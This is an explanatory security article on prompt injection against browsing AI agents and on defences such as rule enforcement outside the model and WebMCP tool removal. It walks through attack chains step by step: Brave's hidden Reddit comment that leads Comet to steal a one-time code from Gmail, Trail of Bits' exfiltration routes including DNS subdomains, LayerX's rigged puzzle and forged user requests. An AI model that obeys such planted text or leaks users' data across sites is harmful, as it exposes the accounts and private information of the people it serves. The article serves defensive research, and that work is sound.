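# Defending web-browsing AI agents against prompt injection, and the exposure that remains over many steps

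## How a browsing agent works and how a web page can give it orders

A browsing agent is a language model that reads web pages and clicks, types or calls tools in a browser to carry out a user's task. (A tool is a named function the agent can call, such as one that opens an address or takes a screenshot.) Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas are browsers with built-in agents. Google has added one to Chrome, and Anthropic offers one as a Chrome extension. The user types a request in ordinary language, and the agent often acts on sites where the user is already logged in.

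Prompt injection is text planted in content the agent reads, written so that the agent follows it as an instruction. Many writers call it indirect prompt injection, because the attacker leaves the text where the agent will find it instead of addressing the agent directly. The attacker needs no stolen password and no bug in the browser's code. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls prompt injection the primary new threat facing all agentic browsers. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, notes that hidden instructions in Reddit posts and comments have already led shipped agents to leak one-time login codes.

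### The loop

Anthropic's developer guide *Browser use tool* gives an example in which the user asks the agent to open a documentation site and explain how to get started. The model replies with two tool calls, one to load the address and one to read the page. It can't do either itself, so a program around the model, called the harness, performs both in a real browser and sends back the results. The second result is a short list of page elements, including a link labelled "Getting started" with the tag ref_2 and a search box with the tag ref_3. The model can then request a click on ref_2. The harness clicks the link and sends the new page's contents back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model answers in plain text instead of requesting another action.

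That list comes from the accessibility tree, the outline of buttons, links and labels that browsers prepare for screen readers. Other agents read the page's HTML, or look at a screenshot and name the spot to click, and many combine two of these. The choice affects what an attacker can hide. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven agentic browsers in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. ChatGPT Atlas and Claude for Chrome read page elements that were invisible to the user, while Comet and Gemini in Chrome did not. A screenshot shows a button but not the address it leads to.

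A model's context is everything it receives when it chooses its next step, including text and images. Google tells developers who use its Computer Use tool to append each model reply and each action's result to the history at every step, so by the tenth step the context may still contain nine earlier pages. Some designs keep less. Agents in the benchmark *ANGLER* (2026) get only the task, the current page and the previous action. One harness in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) holds the context under 26,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) by replacing the oldest turns with a short summary of facts. Planted text from a replaced turn stays in the context only if the summary includes it.

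### One stream of tokens

The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the web pages and its own earlier replies as one sequence of tokens. Markers in the sequence show which parts came from the user and which from a tool. Training teaches the model to give the user's words more authority than a web page's. But the markers are tokens too, and nothing forces the model to follow them.

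Older software had a similar problem and mostly solved it. If a website pastes a visitor's input straight into a database command, the visitor can write commands, an attack known as SQL injection. The fix is to set the structure of the command first and add the input afterwards, so that the database can never read the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that a language model can't separate instructions from data in this way, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with real powers that an outsider can trick into using them on the outsider's behalf.

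*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how a model identifies who is speaking. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read from a model's internal activity which speaker it takes a token to come from. They used identical, neutral web text wrapped in different speaker markers, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the marker. They then marked all of a short conversation about gardening as user text. Passages written in the style of the model's private reasoning still registered as reasoning at 85% and as user text at only 2%, which shows that style had more influence than the marker. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, success rose from 2% where the measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. That is a correlation, but a second test suggests a causal link. When the researchers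 reworded attack text to remove its borrowed style but keep its argument, success fell from 61% to 10%.

A model can refuse a familiar attack and still follow a new one, because it may have learned to recognize suspicious phrases more than to tell who is giving an instruction.

### Who writes an honest page

An attacker can put instructions on a website that someone else owns. A product page contains sellers' descriptions, customers' reviews and advertisements, and a software project's page contains bug reports from strangers. Scripts from outside companies add chat boxes, payment forms and recommendations while the page loads. According to Iqbal, 92% of pages involve at least one such third party, and at least half of the top thousand sites have 66 or more. Some of these load further third parties that the site's owner never chose.

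Websites strip code out of what visitors post, because a stranger's code would run with the site's authority. A sentence in plain English passes this filter because it's harmless to a browser, but an agent may treat it as a command.

The browser also doesn't reliably record who wrote each part of a page. When an outside script writes text into the main page, the browser treats that text as the site's own. Across 1,270 real pages, Iqbal found that this method attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the wrong author. A defence that trusts whatever the browser labels as the site's own text will therefore also trust a lot of third-party text.

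### Origins, and what an agent carries across them

Browsers separate websites by origin, which is the scheme, host and port of a web address. Two pages under http://www.example.com share an origin. Changing http to https, dropping the "www" or adding port 8080 makes the origin different. The same-origin policy stops scripts from one origin from reading another origin's data. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* describes its purpose as letting users visit untrusted sites, such as a dubious forum, "without those web sites interfering" with their sessions on honest ones, such as a bank open in another tab.

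The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not people, who can copy a figure from a bank's page and paste it into a forum. An agent is software, but the browser lets it act as the user. It can read the bank page into its context and, some steps later, type the figure into the forum. The browser doesn't block this because no script has crossed the boundary between the two sites.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports how often this goes wrong. Agents first did an ordinary task on one of ten kinds of page with made-up private data, such as a bank's, an airline's or a pharmacy's. They then visited an imitation of a public site where planted text asked for that data. The researchers counted a violation only when the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted. With hand-written attacks on the open-source browser BrowserOS running GPT-5.4, the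 violation rate ranged from 3% for personnel records on an imitation Reddit to 100% for most kinds of data on an imitation Google Form. Without planted text, agents that visited the two pages in turn leaked nothing. But even without an attack, they leaked data every time when the private page was in a frame inside the public one and the user asked them to summarize everything visible and write the summary in a text box on the public page.

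Roesner and Kohlbrenner write that when an agent can read across origins, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. They carried out a cross-origin theft on ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode. They also found the preconditions for it in three other products, but their simple injections failed there.

Forbidding agents to cross origins would solve the problem but make them nearly useless, because the tasks users give them require it. *Site Isolation is Dead*, by Lee, Keum and colleagues, gives the example of a user who wants a news article in one tab summarised in an email written in another.

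### A harmless errand in five steps

Suppose a user who is logged in to her webmail asks an agent to compare the price of a kettle at two shops and email the cheaper offer to her sister.

| Step | New text in the context | Outsiders who could have written some of it | Later steps it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the kettle's page at Shop A | Product page | Sellers, reviewers, advertisers | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
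| 2. Read the kettle's page at Shop B | Product page | Sellers, reviewers, advertisers | 3, 4, 5 |
| 3. Compare the prices | The agent's own note | None directly, though the note may repeat planted text | 4, 5 |
| 4. Open webmail and find the sister's address | Inbox, contacts | Anyone who has emailed the user | 5 |
| 5. Write and send the email | Confirmation that it went | Practically nobody | None in this task |

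A hostile review at Shop A could, at its mildest, make the agent record a false price, which would spoil step 3 and put a wrong recommendation in the sister's inbox. A worse review could contain an instruction to reveal the contents of recent emails. That instruction has no effect at step 1, because the agent has no mailbox open. But the agent opens one at step 4 and has the user's permission to send a message at step 5, and closing the shop's tab does not remove the review from its context. The review's author could never have reached the mailbox with a script on the shop's page.

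A hostile email at step 4 can also contain instructions to reveal what the agent read at steps 1 and 2. This matters little if those pages described kettles, but a lot if the first was a bank statement. An agent that kept only the current page would be safer from this attack, but to compare two shops it would have to carry a note from one to the other, and that note is itself a channel between the pages.

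### Changing the odds and enforcing a rule

One family of defences makes the model less likely to obey planted text. Developers train it on known attacks, or wrap page content in special markers and tell the model to treat that content as data, a technique called spotlighting. They may also add a separate model, either a detector that inspects pages for injections or a critic that checks a proposed action against the user's request. These defences are probabilistic because each relies on a model's judgement, which can be wrong. Anthropic trains its model to resist injections and scans what the browser returns, but still warns developers that Claude "sometimes follows instructions found in page content".

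Attackers are more likely to get past such defences if they can keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, on coding tasks, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time, so some targets evidently resisted repeated attempts. A 63% success rate still leaves an agent poorly protected on a site where anyone can post a hundred comments.

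The other family of defenses enforces a rule in ordinary software outside the model. The harness might refuse to open any origin that is not on a list, or hold every outgoing email until the user approves it. It applies the rule even when a page has completely misled the model. Iqbal's INTACT is one such system. It shows the model one page element at a time, permits only actions that the element supports, and asks the user before acting on third-party content. In a test on 1,091 real pages with planted attacks, 12.8% of the attacks got past INTACT's planning stage, compared with 73.1% for a conventional planner, and those that did could at most produce a request for the user's consent. The isolation disrupted 3.7% of tasks. INTACT covers only the page on which the agent is currently planning, so attacks that span several pages are outside its scope.

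In the kettle errand, a list of permitted origins would have to include both shops and the webmail, so it would do nothing about the false price and little about the copied emails. An approval request would help if the user read the draft, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner point to research in which people stop reading warnings that appear too often.

The two families also mix in practice. Google's (2026) guidance for agent developers lists among its "deterministic" guardrails an instruction telling the model to note a label on untrusted content, which has no effect if the model ignores it. The browser enforces Chrome's limit on origins, but according to Parker, a model judges whether a new origin is relevant to the task.

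### Three measures

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal, as each study defines that goal. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) separates three outcomes: the agent lands on the attacker's page, it interacts with that page, or it completes the harmful act. If an agent clicks a false "session expired" notice but leaves after seeing a strange sign-in form, the attack counts as a success in a study that measures clicks and a failure in one that measures stolen passwords.

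Task completion is the share of runs in which the agent finishes what the user asked. It needs to be considered alongside attack success rate, since an agent that refuses to read anything has an attack success rate of zero. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, a design that enforces rules outside the model, let no injection through within its threat model on the AgentDojo benchmark. They also report that it completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

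In an adaptive attack, unlike a fixed one, the attacker revises the attack in response to the defence. The adaptive attacker in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues knows how the defence works, but not its internal weights, and has up to ten rounds to reword a pop-up after seeing how the defended agent reacts. These attacks completed the harmful act about 92% of the time on average across 21 defence configurations. A sign-in attack counted as completed if the agent typed anything into the attacker's form.

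## The Comet attack of August 2025

In July 2025, researchers at Brave attacked Perplexity's Comet in the same way as the hypothetical hostile review in the kettle errand. Brave makes a competing browser and was studying Comet while building its own agent. Chaikin and Sahib published the details in *Agentic Browser Security* on 20 August. They found that when a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet passed part of the page to its model without distinguishing the page's words from the user's.

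### From a summary to a stolen account

In their demonstration, the researchers hid instructions in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks on it. The user opened the page, clicked Comet's button for summarizing it, and did nothing more. The agent opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address there. It then entered that address on Perplexity's login page, and Perplexity emailed the user a one-time passcode. The agent opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the passcode. It then replied to the Reddit comment with the address and the passcode, which were enough to take over the user's Perplexity account.

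The attack needed the agent to reach a login form, but the user was already logged in to Perplexity. The comment therefore sent the agent to Perplexity's address with an extra dot at the end. Browsers treat the two addresses as different hosts, so the existing login did not carry over.

| What the agent did | Ordinary protection | Why it did not help | What would have stopped the attack here |
|---|---|---|---|
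| Read the comment with the rest of the page | Websites strip code out of visitors' posts | The comment was plain text | Summarizing with a model that has no tools |
| Read the email address on Perplexity's account page | The same-origin policy stops Reddit's scripts from reading Perplexity's pages | The agent opened the page as the user | Keeping the agent on Reddit during a summary |
| Requested a passcode | Browsers keep logins for different hosts apart | The separation produced the login form the attacker wanted | Asking the user before any login |
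| Read the passcode in Gmail | Only the user should be able to open the mailbox | The agent was using the user's session | Asking before opening email, or running the agent without the user's logins |
| Replied on Reddit | The same-origin policy limits what sites can read from each other | The reply was an ordinary post | Showing the user the reply before posting it |

The agent left the Reddit page after the first step, but the comment stayed in its context, and the agent kept following the comment's instructions on Perplexity, in Gmail and back on Reddit.

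Taking away the agent's tools during a summary would have interfered least with the user's task, because a summary needs no clicks. Chaikin and Sahib ask whether a browser needs to be able to open a user's email when the user only wants a Reddit discussion summarized. Without tools, the agent could still have been misled into writing a false summary, but it couldn't have opened the mailbox. Showing the user the final reply before the agent posted it would also have protected the passcode in this demonstration. But that check covers only replies, and the agent could have sent the same data by opening an address on the attacker's site with the passcode written into it.

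Chaikin and Sahib also recommend that the browser separate the user's words from the page's when it assembles the context. Separation alone would probably not have stopped the attack, since models can confuse the two even when markers separate them, and Chaikin and Sahib warn that the model's output remains unsafe once it has read the page. They therefore recommend independently checking each proposed action against the user's request. Such a check would have easily detected this attack, because opening Gmail has nothing to do with summarizing a Reddit page.

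Checking whether an action matches the user's request would be less effective against ordinary fraud. The security firm Guardio tested Comet in the same period. According to Tom's Hardware's *Perplexity's AI-powered Comet browser leaves users vulnerable to phishing scams*, Comet would buy a fake Apple Watch from a site that most people would recognize as a likely scam. It also followed a link in a phishing email and asked the user for bank login details. If the user has asked for a watch, buying one matches the request, so the check would not flag the purchase.

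### The fixes

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it and made a first fix two days later, but Brave retested on 28 July and found the fix incomplete. On 13 August the attack appeared to be blocked, and Brave published the details a week later. Later testing showed that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again.

Perplexity's head of communications said, "This vulnerability is fixed," according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. The article adds that Perplexity did not publish which flaws it had repaired and which remained. Both companies could be right if Perplexity had blocked the original demonstration but variants of it still worked. Outsiders can't easily check this because Comet's code is not public.

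Perplexity knew about this type of attack before it launched Comet. It had hired the security firm Trail of Bits to audit the browser in April 2025, and *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes the results. The testers built several exploits, each of which sent the user's Gmail messages to an attacker's server after the user asked for a summary of the attacker's page. Some pages imitated a security check, and others imitated system instructions or a message from the user. In one exploit, the page told the agent to copy the text of a second page on the same site as part of an anti-abuse check, but the second page redirected to Gmail. A safeguard that checked only the address the agent requested would not have flagged the request.

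Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, credits the audit with helping to "identify and close these gaps before launch". Three months later, Brave used the same trigger, a request for a summary, to reach the same mailbox. The repairs seem to have addressed the specific exploits better than the underlying weakness. The audit also showed that a model's resistance can depend on small details. One fake warning worked only while it contained three accidental spelling mistakes, and the agent recognized it as fraudulent once the testers corrected them.

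In October Brave disclosed that Comet could also be attacked through images. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, hid instructions in faint blue text on a yellow background. People could hardly see the text, but when a user took a screenshot and asked about it, Comet extracted the words and passed them to its model with the question. Filters that inspect only a page's text would miss this. Chaikin and Sahib also found that Fellou, another agentic browser, sent a page's visible content to its model when the user only asked it to open the page. They had reported that flaw to Fellou on 20 August.

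*Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a summary on Sahib's own website, says OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in ChatGPT Atlas, but does not specify which.

### Four ways for data to cross a boundary

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by Trail of Bits in January 2026, describes such attacks more generally. It distinguishes four trust zones: the agent's chat context, the outside servers that run the model, the websites where the user has private data, and the rest of the internet. Every tool moves data between zones, and Trail of Bits sorts the unwanted movements into four classes.

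| Class | Movement of data | Harmless use | Occurrence in Brave's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted content enters the chat context | Reading a page to summarize it | The agent reads the Reddit comment |
| CTX_IN (context in) | Private data from a website enters the chat context | Finding a delivery date in an email | The agent reads the email address and the passcode |
| REV_CTX_IN (reverse context in) | Data from the chat context changes the user's state on a website or in the browser | Logging the user in | The agent starts a login with the user's address |
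| CTX_OUT (context out) | Data from the chat context leaves in a request to the outside | Opening a link | The agent posts the reply |

An INJECTION alone can mislead the user. Trail of Bits planted text in a document and got an agent to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. When the testers combined INJECTION with REV_CTX_IN, a page made the agent open a login link that silently logged the user into an account the attacker controlled. Users who didn't notice might then enter private information there. INJECTION and CTX_OUT together leak the conversation, and adding CTX_IN also exposes data from any site where the user is logged in.

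The separate actions in an attack can look innocent. In one test, the planted text told the agent to search for nearby restaurants, work out which city most of them were in, and open a web address containing that city's name. Users regularly ask agents to search, count and open pages, but the search engine had personalized its results, so the city revealed where the user was.

CTX_OUT is especially hard to block. Trail of Bits had an agent open a made-up subdomain of Wikipedia, a permitted site, with the stolen data in the subdomain's name. Before a browser can open an address, it has to look up the name in the domain name system (DNS), and an attacker watching the network can read the name if that query is unencrypted. A list of permitted sites therefore does not necessarily stop data from leaving, even when every site on it is trustworthy.

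Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents with a rule that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. The browser would record the origin of every page or file that enters the chat. The agent could send requests anywhere if no origin was on record, only to the recorded origin if there was one, and nowhere if there were two or more. This rule would have stopped the agent in Brave's attack from going from Reddit to Perplexity's account page. It would also have stopped the agent in the kettle errand from going from Shop A to Shop B, so the rule as stated would rule out comparison shopping.

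The rule also permits data theft within a single site. Trail of Bits sent a user a malicious direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary of the page or of the latest message, the agent collected contact names or snippets of other messages. An agent able to use Instagram's chat could send this data to the attacker without leaving Instagram.

A simpler measure is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins. The agent then can't read the mailbox, but it also can't answer the user's email unless the user logs in again. Trail of Bits did not name the products it tested because their makers declined to coordinate on disclosure, so users can't tell whether those makers have fixed anything.

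### LayerX's rigged puzzle

In June 2026 the security firm LayerX published an attack that worked on all six tools the firm tested: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Anthropic's Chrome extension. The researchers built a web page with a puzzle that accepted only wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and asked each agent to solve it. Once the agent had worked out the pattern, the puzzle's next step was to open another page and copy the contents of a text box. That page redirected to the user's work repository on GitHub, and the agents handed over the login credentials in a file the researchers had left there for the test.

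LayerX says the attack worked because the game convinced the agents that they were in a fiction where their usual rules did not apply. That may be right, but the redirect could also explain part of the result, since a similar redirect had worked on Comet in the April 2025 audit without any game. LayerX does not describe a version of the puzzle with correct answers, which would have helped separate the two effects.

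LayerX's success against all six products is also limited evidence. LayerX describes one scenario and gives no success rate over repeated attempts, and the user had to ask the agent to play a game on a hostile page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, using simple injections, completed a theft on only one of seven browsers. Still, the LayerX result shows that all six products had the access needed for the theft and that a well-chosen story could get each of them to use it.

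LayerX had reported the attack to Perplexity on 20 October 2025, to OpenAI and the three smaller companies on 30 October, and to Anthropic on 26 January 2026. The published result therefore concerns versions several months old. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by 24 June, OpenAI had fixed the problem and Perplexity had closed the report without acting. Fellou, Genspark and Sigma had not replied. Anthropic had attempted a fix, but LayerX found that it failed.

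LayerX recommends that agents ask the user before reading from a logged-in account, and argues that one such question about the GitHub repository "would break the chain". Asking at that point protects the user more than asking before the final message, because it keeps the private data out of the agent's context, so there is no need to block the ways that data could be sent out. But many legitimate tasks would also trigger the question, so users might stop reading it.

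### Forged requests from the user

Lee and colleagues presented a study at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in which they attacked the channel that carries the user's own requests. They tested two open-source agentic browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven Chrome extensions. Browsers run each website in its own process, a protection called site isolation, so a hostile page that takes over its process still can't reach other sites. An attacker normally needs a second bug to escape from the process.

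In most of the tools that Lee and colleagues tested, one bug was enough for an attack. The captured process could send the agent's software an internal message in the same format as a request typed by the user, and the software did not check where the message came from. Eight of the nine tools accepted these forged requests. The exception, WebPilot, only reads and summarizes pages. All nine also let the captured process read stored data, which included the key to the user's account with a model provider in seven tools and the user's name and email address in the other two. In one demonstration, BrowserOS opened a test copy of a conference submission site, downloaded the user's unpublished paper and sent its abstract to the attacker.

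Ordinary software can prevent this by checking the sender of each message against the browser's own record and rejecting requests from web pages. Training the model to distrust web pages would not, because the forged request reaches it as the user's own. BrowserOS addressed the reported flaws and moved to a new design, in which the user's requests go to a small server on the user's computer. Lee and colleagues found that a hostile page could send forged requests to that server without exploiting any memory bug. The other makers had not replied when the paper went to press.

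The symposium's reviewers objected that the original attack works only if the attacker finds or obtains an unknown memory bug. Lee and colleagues replied that from 2023 to 2025 a Chrome bug of the necessary kind became public at least once every two months on average. Their demonstration used known bugs in an old version of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome. Trail of Bits observed that many agentic browsers run Chromium builds that are weeks or months behind on security patches. To attack those browsers, an attacker may only need a bug that Google has already fixed in Chrome.

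Malicious extensions could also manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome, according to *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

Lee and colleagues also tested ordinary prompt injection on 100 tasks by planting text in web pages. The text contained an instruction for a single action, opening an address, and the attack succeeded 89% of the time on BrowserOS and 52% on Nanobrowser, one of the extensions. Injections with instructions for several actions in a row consistently failed in exploratory tests.

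That seems to conflict with Brave's attack, which needed a series of actions. But Brave wrote its attack by hand for Comet, while Lee and colleagues generated theirs with a standard tool. The agents in their test were also not very capable. Without an attack, BrowserOS completed only 20% of its tasks and Nanobrowser 27%. An agent that usually fails at the user's tasks may also fail at the attacker's, in which case the protection would disappear as agents improve.

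The same experiment tested a defence close to the independent check that Brave had recommended. The agent's planner no longer received web pages, and a second model compared each proposed action with the user's request, the plan and the earlier actions. No attack succeeded on either tool. On BrowserOS, keeping pages from the planner stopped 85 of the 100 attacks, and the second model blocked the other 15. Task completion fell from 20% to 14% on BrowserOS and rose from 27% to 29% on Nanobrowser, whose planner had never received web pages.

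Some of the lost tasks could not be planned correctly without information from the page. In one, the planner had to open a trending post on a forum, but it had no information about how the forum had sorted its posts and chose the wrong one. The attacks were also easy for the second model to recognize, because each tried to open an address unrelated to the task. Lee and colleagues adapted the attacks to break out of the markers that BrowserOS puts around page content, but did not rewrite them to deceive the second model.

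## WebMCP and the removal of a page's tools when the user moves on

In the attacks on Comet and its competitors, the agent's maker supplied the tools, and a hostile page could only trick the agent into misusing them. WebMCP, a draft web standard, lets a page supply its own tools. A shop's page might offer one tool that searches its stock and another that adds an item to the basket, so the agent doesn't have to find the right buttons. Browsers and agents then need a rule for what happens to these tools when the user leaves the site.

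### How a page offers a tool

A page registers a tool by giving the browser a name, a description in ordinary language, an input schema that lists the values the tool accepts, and a JavaScript function. Klepper and Beaufort (2026), in *Imperative API*, use a pizza-building page as an example. Its tool is named toggle_layer and described as controlling the sauce and the cheese. The schema accepts a layer and an action (add, remove or toggle). If the agent calls the tool with "cheese-layer" and "add", the browser runs the page's function, which adds cheese to the pizza and returns a one-line confirmation to the agent.

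The agent asks the browser for the page's current list of tools. The model sees each tool's name, description and schema but not the function's code, so it can't check what the function does. The list can change during a task. In a demonstration described by AI Engineer (2026), a maze game at first offers only a tool for starting a game. Once the agent has called it, the page offers tools for moving through the maze.

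Developers like this arrangement partly because it uses fewer tokens. An agent that works from screenshots has to look at the page again after every click. According to InfoQ (2026), one early implementer measured a drop of about 90% in token use after replacing that loop with WebMCP tools.

The function runs inside the page, so it has the user's login and can reach anything the page's other scripts can reach. Huang (2025), in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, notes that an attacker can plant instructions in a tool's name and description or in the text it returns. Even an honest shop's tool can return a customer review that contains such instructions. Chrome for Developers (2026) therefore asks sites to attach a hint to any tool that returns strangers' text. It also asks them to mark tools that only read data and tools that do something irreversible. These hints help when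 the site is honest, but a hostile script can mark a tool as read-only even if it sends the user's data to an attacker.

### From MCP-B to WebMCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format through which programs offer tools to language models. Alex Nahas was building MCP servers at Amazon and found it hard to give them proper permission to act for a user. In July 2025 he released MCP-B, which avoids the problem by putting the server inside the web page, where the user is already logged in.

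A browser extension connects to every open tab that offers tools and collects the tools in a central hub, which presents them all to the model. MCP-B's (2025) draft specification gives the tools names such as website_tool_example_com_tab1_getCart, so that the hub can send each call to the right tab. If the agent calls a tool that only a background tab offers, the hub sends the call to that tab.

Readers on Hacker News pointed out the danger on the day of the launch. One described a user with a banking site and a rogue site open at once, and asked what would stop the rogue site from telling the agent to include data the agent had read from the bank. "You're basically building an SOP bypass extension," the commenter wrote, referring to the same-origin policy. MCP-B's hub keeps messages from different tabs apart, but the model reads them all in one context, so data can still leak between tabs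 despite the promise in MCP-B's draft that it won't. Nahas agreed that MCP-B needed a safeguard, and planned to ask the user for confirmation when the agent moves from one domain to another. The commenter also suggested labelling everything in the context with its origin, which resembles the rule that Trail of Bits proposed six months later.

Engineers at Microsoft and Google published the first WebMCP proposal in August 2025. Walderman, Nolan and colleagues (2025) thank Nahas in *WebMCP API Proposal* for sharing his experience. Google had also sketched a similar system, *Script Tools*, in which a page's tools become available when the agent navigates to that page. In WebMCP, the browser is the intermediary between the page and the agent, so no extension has to collect the tools.

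The proposal included a command, provideContext, that cleared all of a page's tools before registering new ones. Walderman and colleagues intended it for sites whose contents change without a page load. By spring 2026, the W3C Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft of *WebMCP* had dropped that command, along with a separate one for removing a single tool. A page now registers each tool with an AbortSignal, a standard JavaScript object for cancelling operations, and triggers the signal to remove the tool.

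In May 2026 the WebMCP group also settled which object the tools should be attached to. Each set of tools was already tied to one document, the browser's working copy of a single loaded page, but scripts reached the tools through an object that can outlast the document. *How should Document-scoped objects interact with window.navigator?* (W3C TAG, 2026), from W3C's architecture reviewers, recommended attaching the tools to the document itself, since every navigation creates a new document.

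In June 2026, Chrome began a public trial of WebMCP with version 149, letting sites sign up to use the feature with real visitors. The built-in browser of ChatGPT's desktop app also supports WebMCP tools, according to *What Is WebMCP?*. WebMCP is still a draft, and MCP Playground's *WebMCP in 2026* reports more than 100 open issues.

### Switching, navigating, closing and changing view

A user can leave a page by switching tabs, navigating to another page in the same tab, or closing the tab. The user can also stay in the same document while everything on the screen changes. Webmail sites, for example, are often single-page applications, which use scripts to replace the inbox with a message or a settings screen without loading a new page.

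| Event | MCP-B draft, July 2025 | WebMCP | Chrome's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching tabs | All tools stay. The hub rewrites descriptions to show which tab is active | Tools stay, because the document is still open | Each call names a tab and a document |
| Navigating | The hub removes the old page's tools unless the page marked them as cached | Tools go with the old document | Cancels calls that are still running |
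| Closing the tab | The hub removes uncached tools. A call to a cached tool opens a new tab | Tools go with the document | The document that a call would name no longer exists |
| Changing view in a single-page application | The page reports changes, or the extension checks every 60 seconds | Tools stay until the page removes them | Same as WebMCP |

MCP-B's cached tools are the clearest example of tools that remain available after the user closes their page, and they persist even after a browser restart. If the agent calls one, the hub reopens the site to run it. This is convenient for a user who often needs the same site, but closing a tab doesn't end the site's access to the agent.

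WebMCP has no such exception, but when a running call is cancelled depends on which interface made it. When the user navigates away, the browser may keep the old document in memory so that the Back button works instantly. According to a comment in Chromium's source code (Chromium, 2026), the ordinary web interface reports a running call as cancelled only when the browser destroys the document. Chrome's agent and its developer tools cancel the call as soon as the navigation happens. If a tool called from the developer tools moves the page to a different origin, the developer tools return an error instead of the tool's result. The reason given in the comment is practical, as the caller would otherwise be left waiting. But the rule also closes a small gap, because a page that the user has left can't use a slow call to add new text to the context.

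It is hard to find a shipping agent whose documentation describes removing a page's tools when the user only switches tabs. The closest is agent-browser, a command-line program for controlling a browser. It sends the model updates about the available tools, and an update with an empty list clears every tool it advertised before. It also invalidates the tools if it can no longer observe the page. These rules keep the model's list accurate, but the documentation does not list a tab switch as a trigger.

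In Chrome, a request to run a page's tool must instead identify both the tab and the document (Chromium, 2025). This lets an agent keep working in one tab while the user reads the news in another. If the browser removed tools whenever the user looked elsewhere, the agent would lose them in the middle of its task. Identifying the document also prevents the agent's calls from reaching a tool of the same name on another page by mistake.

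### Changing view without loading a page

Old tools most easily stay behind in single-page applications. MCPcat warns developers that a tool registered on such a site's home page remains available after the user moves to a different view. The browser can't tell from the document alone that the user has moved on.

WebMCP's designers leave sites to remove a page's tools when the user moves on. According to W3C's (2026) minutes of a meeting on 19 March, Dominic Farolino of Google asked how often pages would need to remove tools, and thought it fine that most developers would register a tool and forget about it. Brandon Walderman of Microsoft replied that sites built from components, such as those using React, should be able to remove a component's tools when the component leaves the screen. React, Angular and Vue now have experimental add-ons that tie a tool to the part of the application it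 belongs to.

Since Chrome 153, removing a tool doesn't stop a call that the agent has already made. A browser test on Searchfox, a site for searching browser source code, checks that the removed tool disappears from the list and that its running call isn't cancelled. Klepper and Beaufort explain that letting the call continue prevents unexpected side effects when a component disappears. If an agent has just asked a shop to place an order, changing the view shouldn't leave the order half finished. But the call's result can arrive after the tool is gone, and the agent will read it.

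All this relies on whoever added the tools to remove them. A careful developer will, but an attacker running a script on the same page has no reason to.

### What removal prevents and what it costs

Removing a page's tools stops the agent from calling them again. In the kettle errand from the first section, suppose Shop A's page offers a tool for checking discounts, and its description lists "any relevant messages" as an input. The agent has no messages to give while it compares kettles, but it does once it opens the user's webmail. If Shop A's tool is still available then, the agent can send the user's emails to the shop by calling it, without opening a page or clicking anything. Removing the tool before the agent opens webmail prevents this.

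For this to work, the software that performs the calls has to refuse any call to a removed tool. Deleting the tool from the model's list is not enough, because its name may still appear in the context and the model can call it again. The agent can also get the tool back by returning to Shop A, where the page will register it again, and a planted instruction could tell it to do so. Removal is therefore more useful alongside a limit on which sites the agent may visit, which Chrome for Developers (2026) also recommends to agent developers.

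Removal also reduces how much text from other sites the model reads. Chrome for Developers recommends at most 500 characters for a tool's description. With a hundred tabs open, each offering five tools with descriptions of that length, a hub like MCP-B's would give the model 250,000 characters written by websites before the agent did anything. Some of those tools would have confusingly similar names, and any of the descriptions could contain an injection. When MCP-B launched, commenters raised the problem of users with hundreds of tabs and proposed letting users turn off all of a tab's tools at once.

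Removing a page's tools when the user moves on adds work to tasks that alternate between tabs. An agent that needs only one price from each of two shops can write down the first before it leaves. But an agent looking for a flight that fits around the user's appointments might check a date with the airline's tool, look for conflicts with the calendar's tool, and repeat this for a dozen dates. If each tab switch removes the previous tab's tools, the agent has to switch tabs and collect the tools again for every date. Some pages take time to register their tools, and from Chrome 160 a page can ask agents to wait for up to ten seconds.

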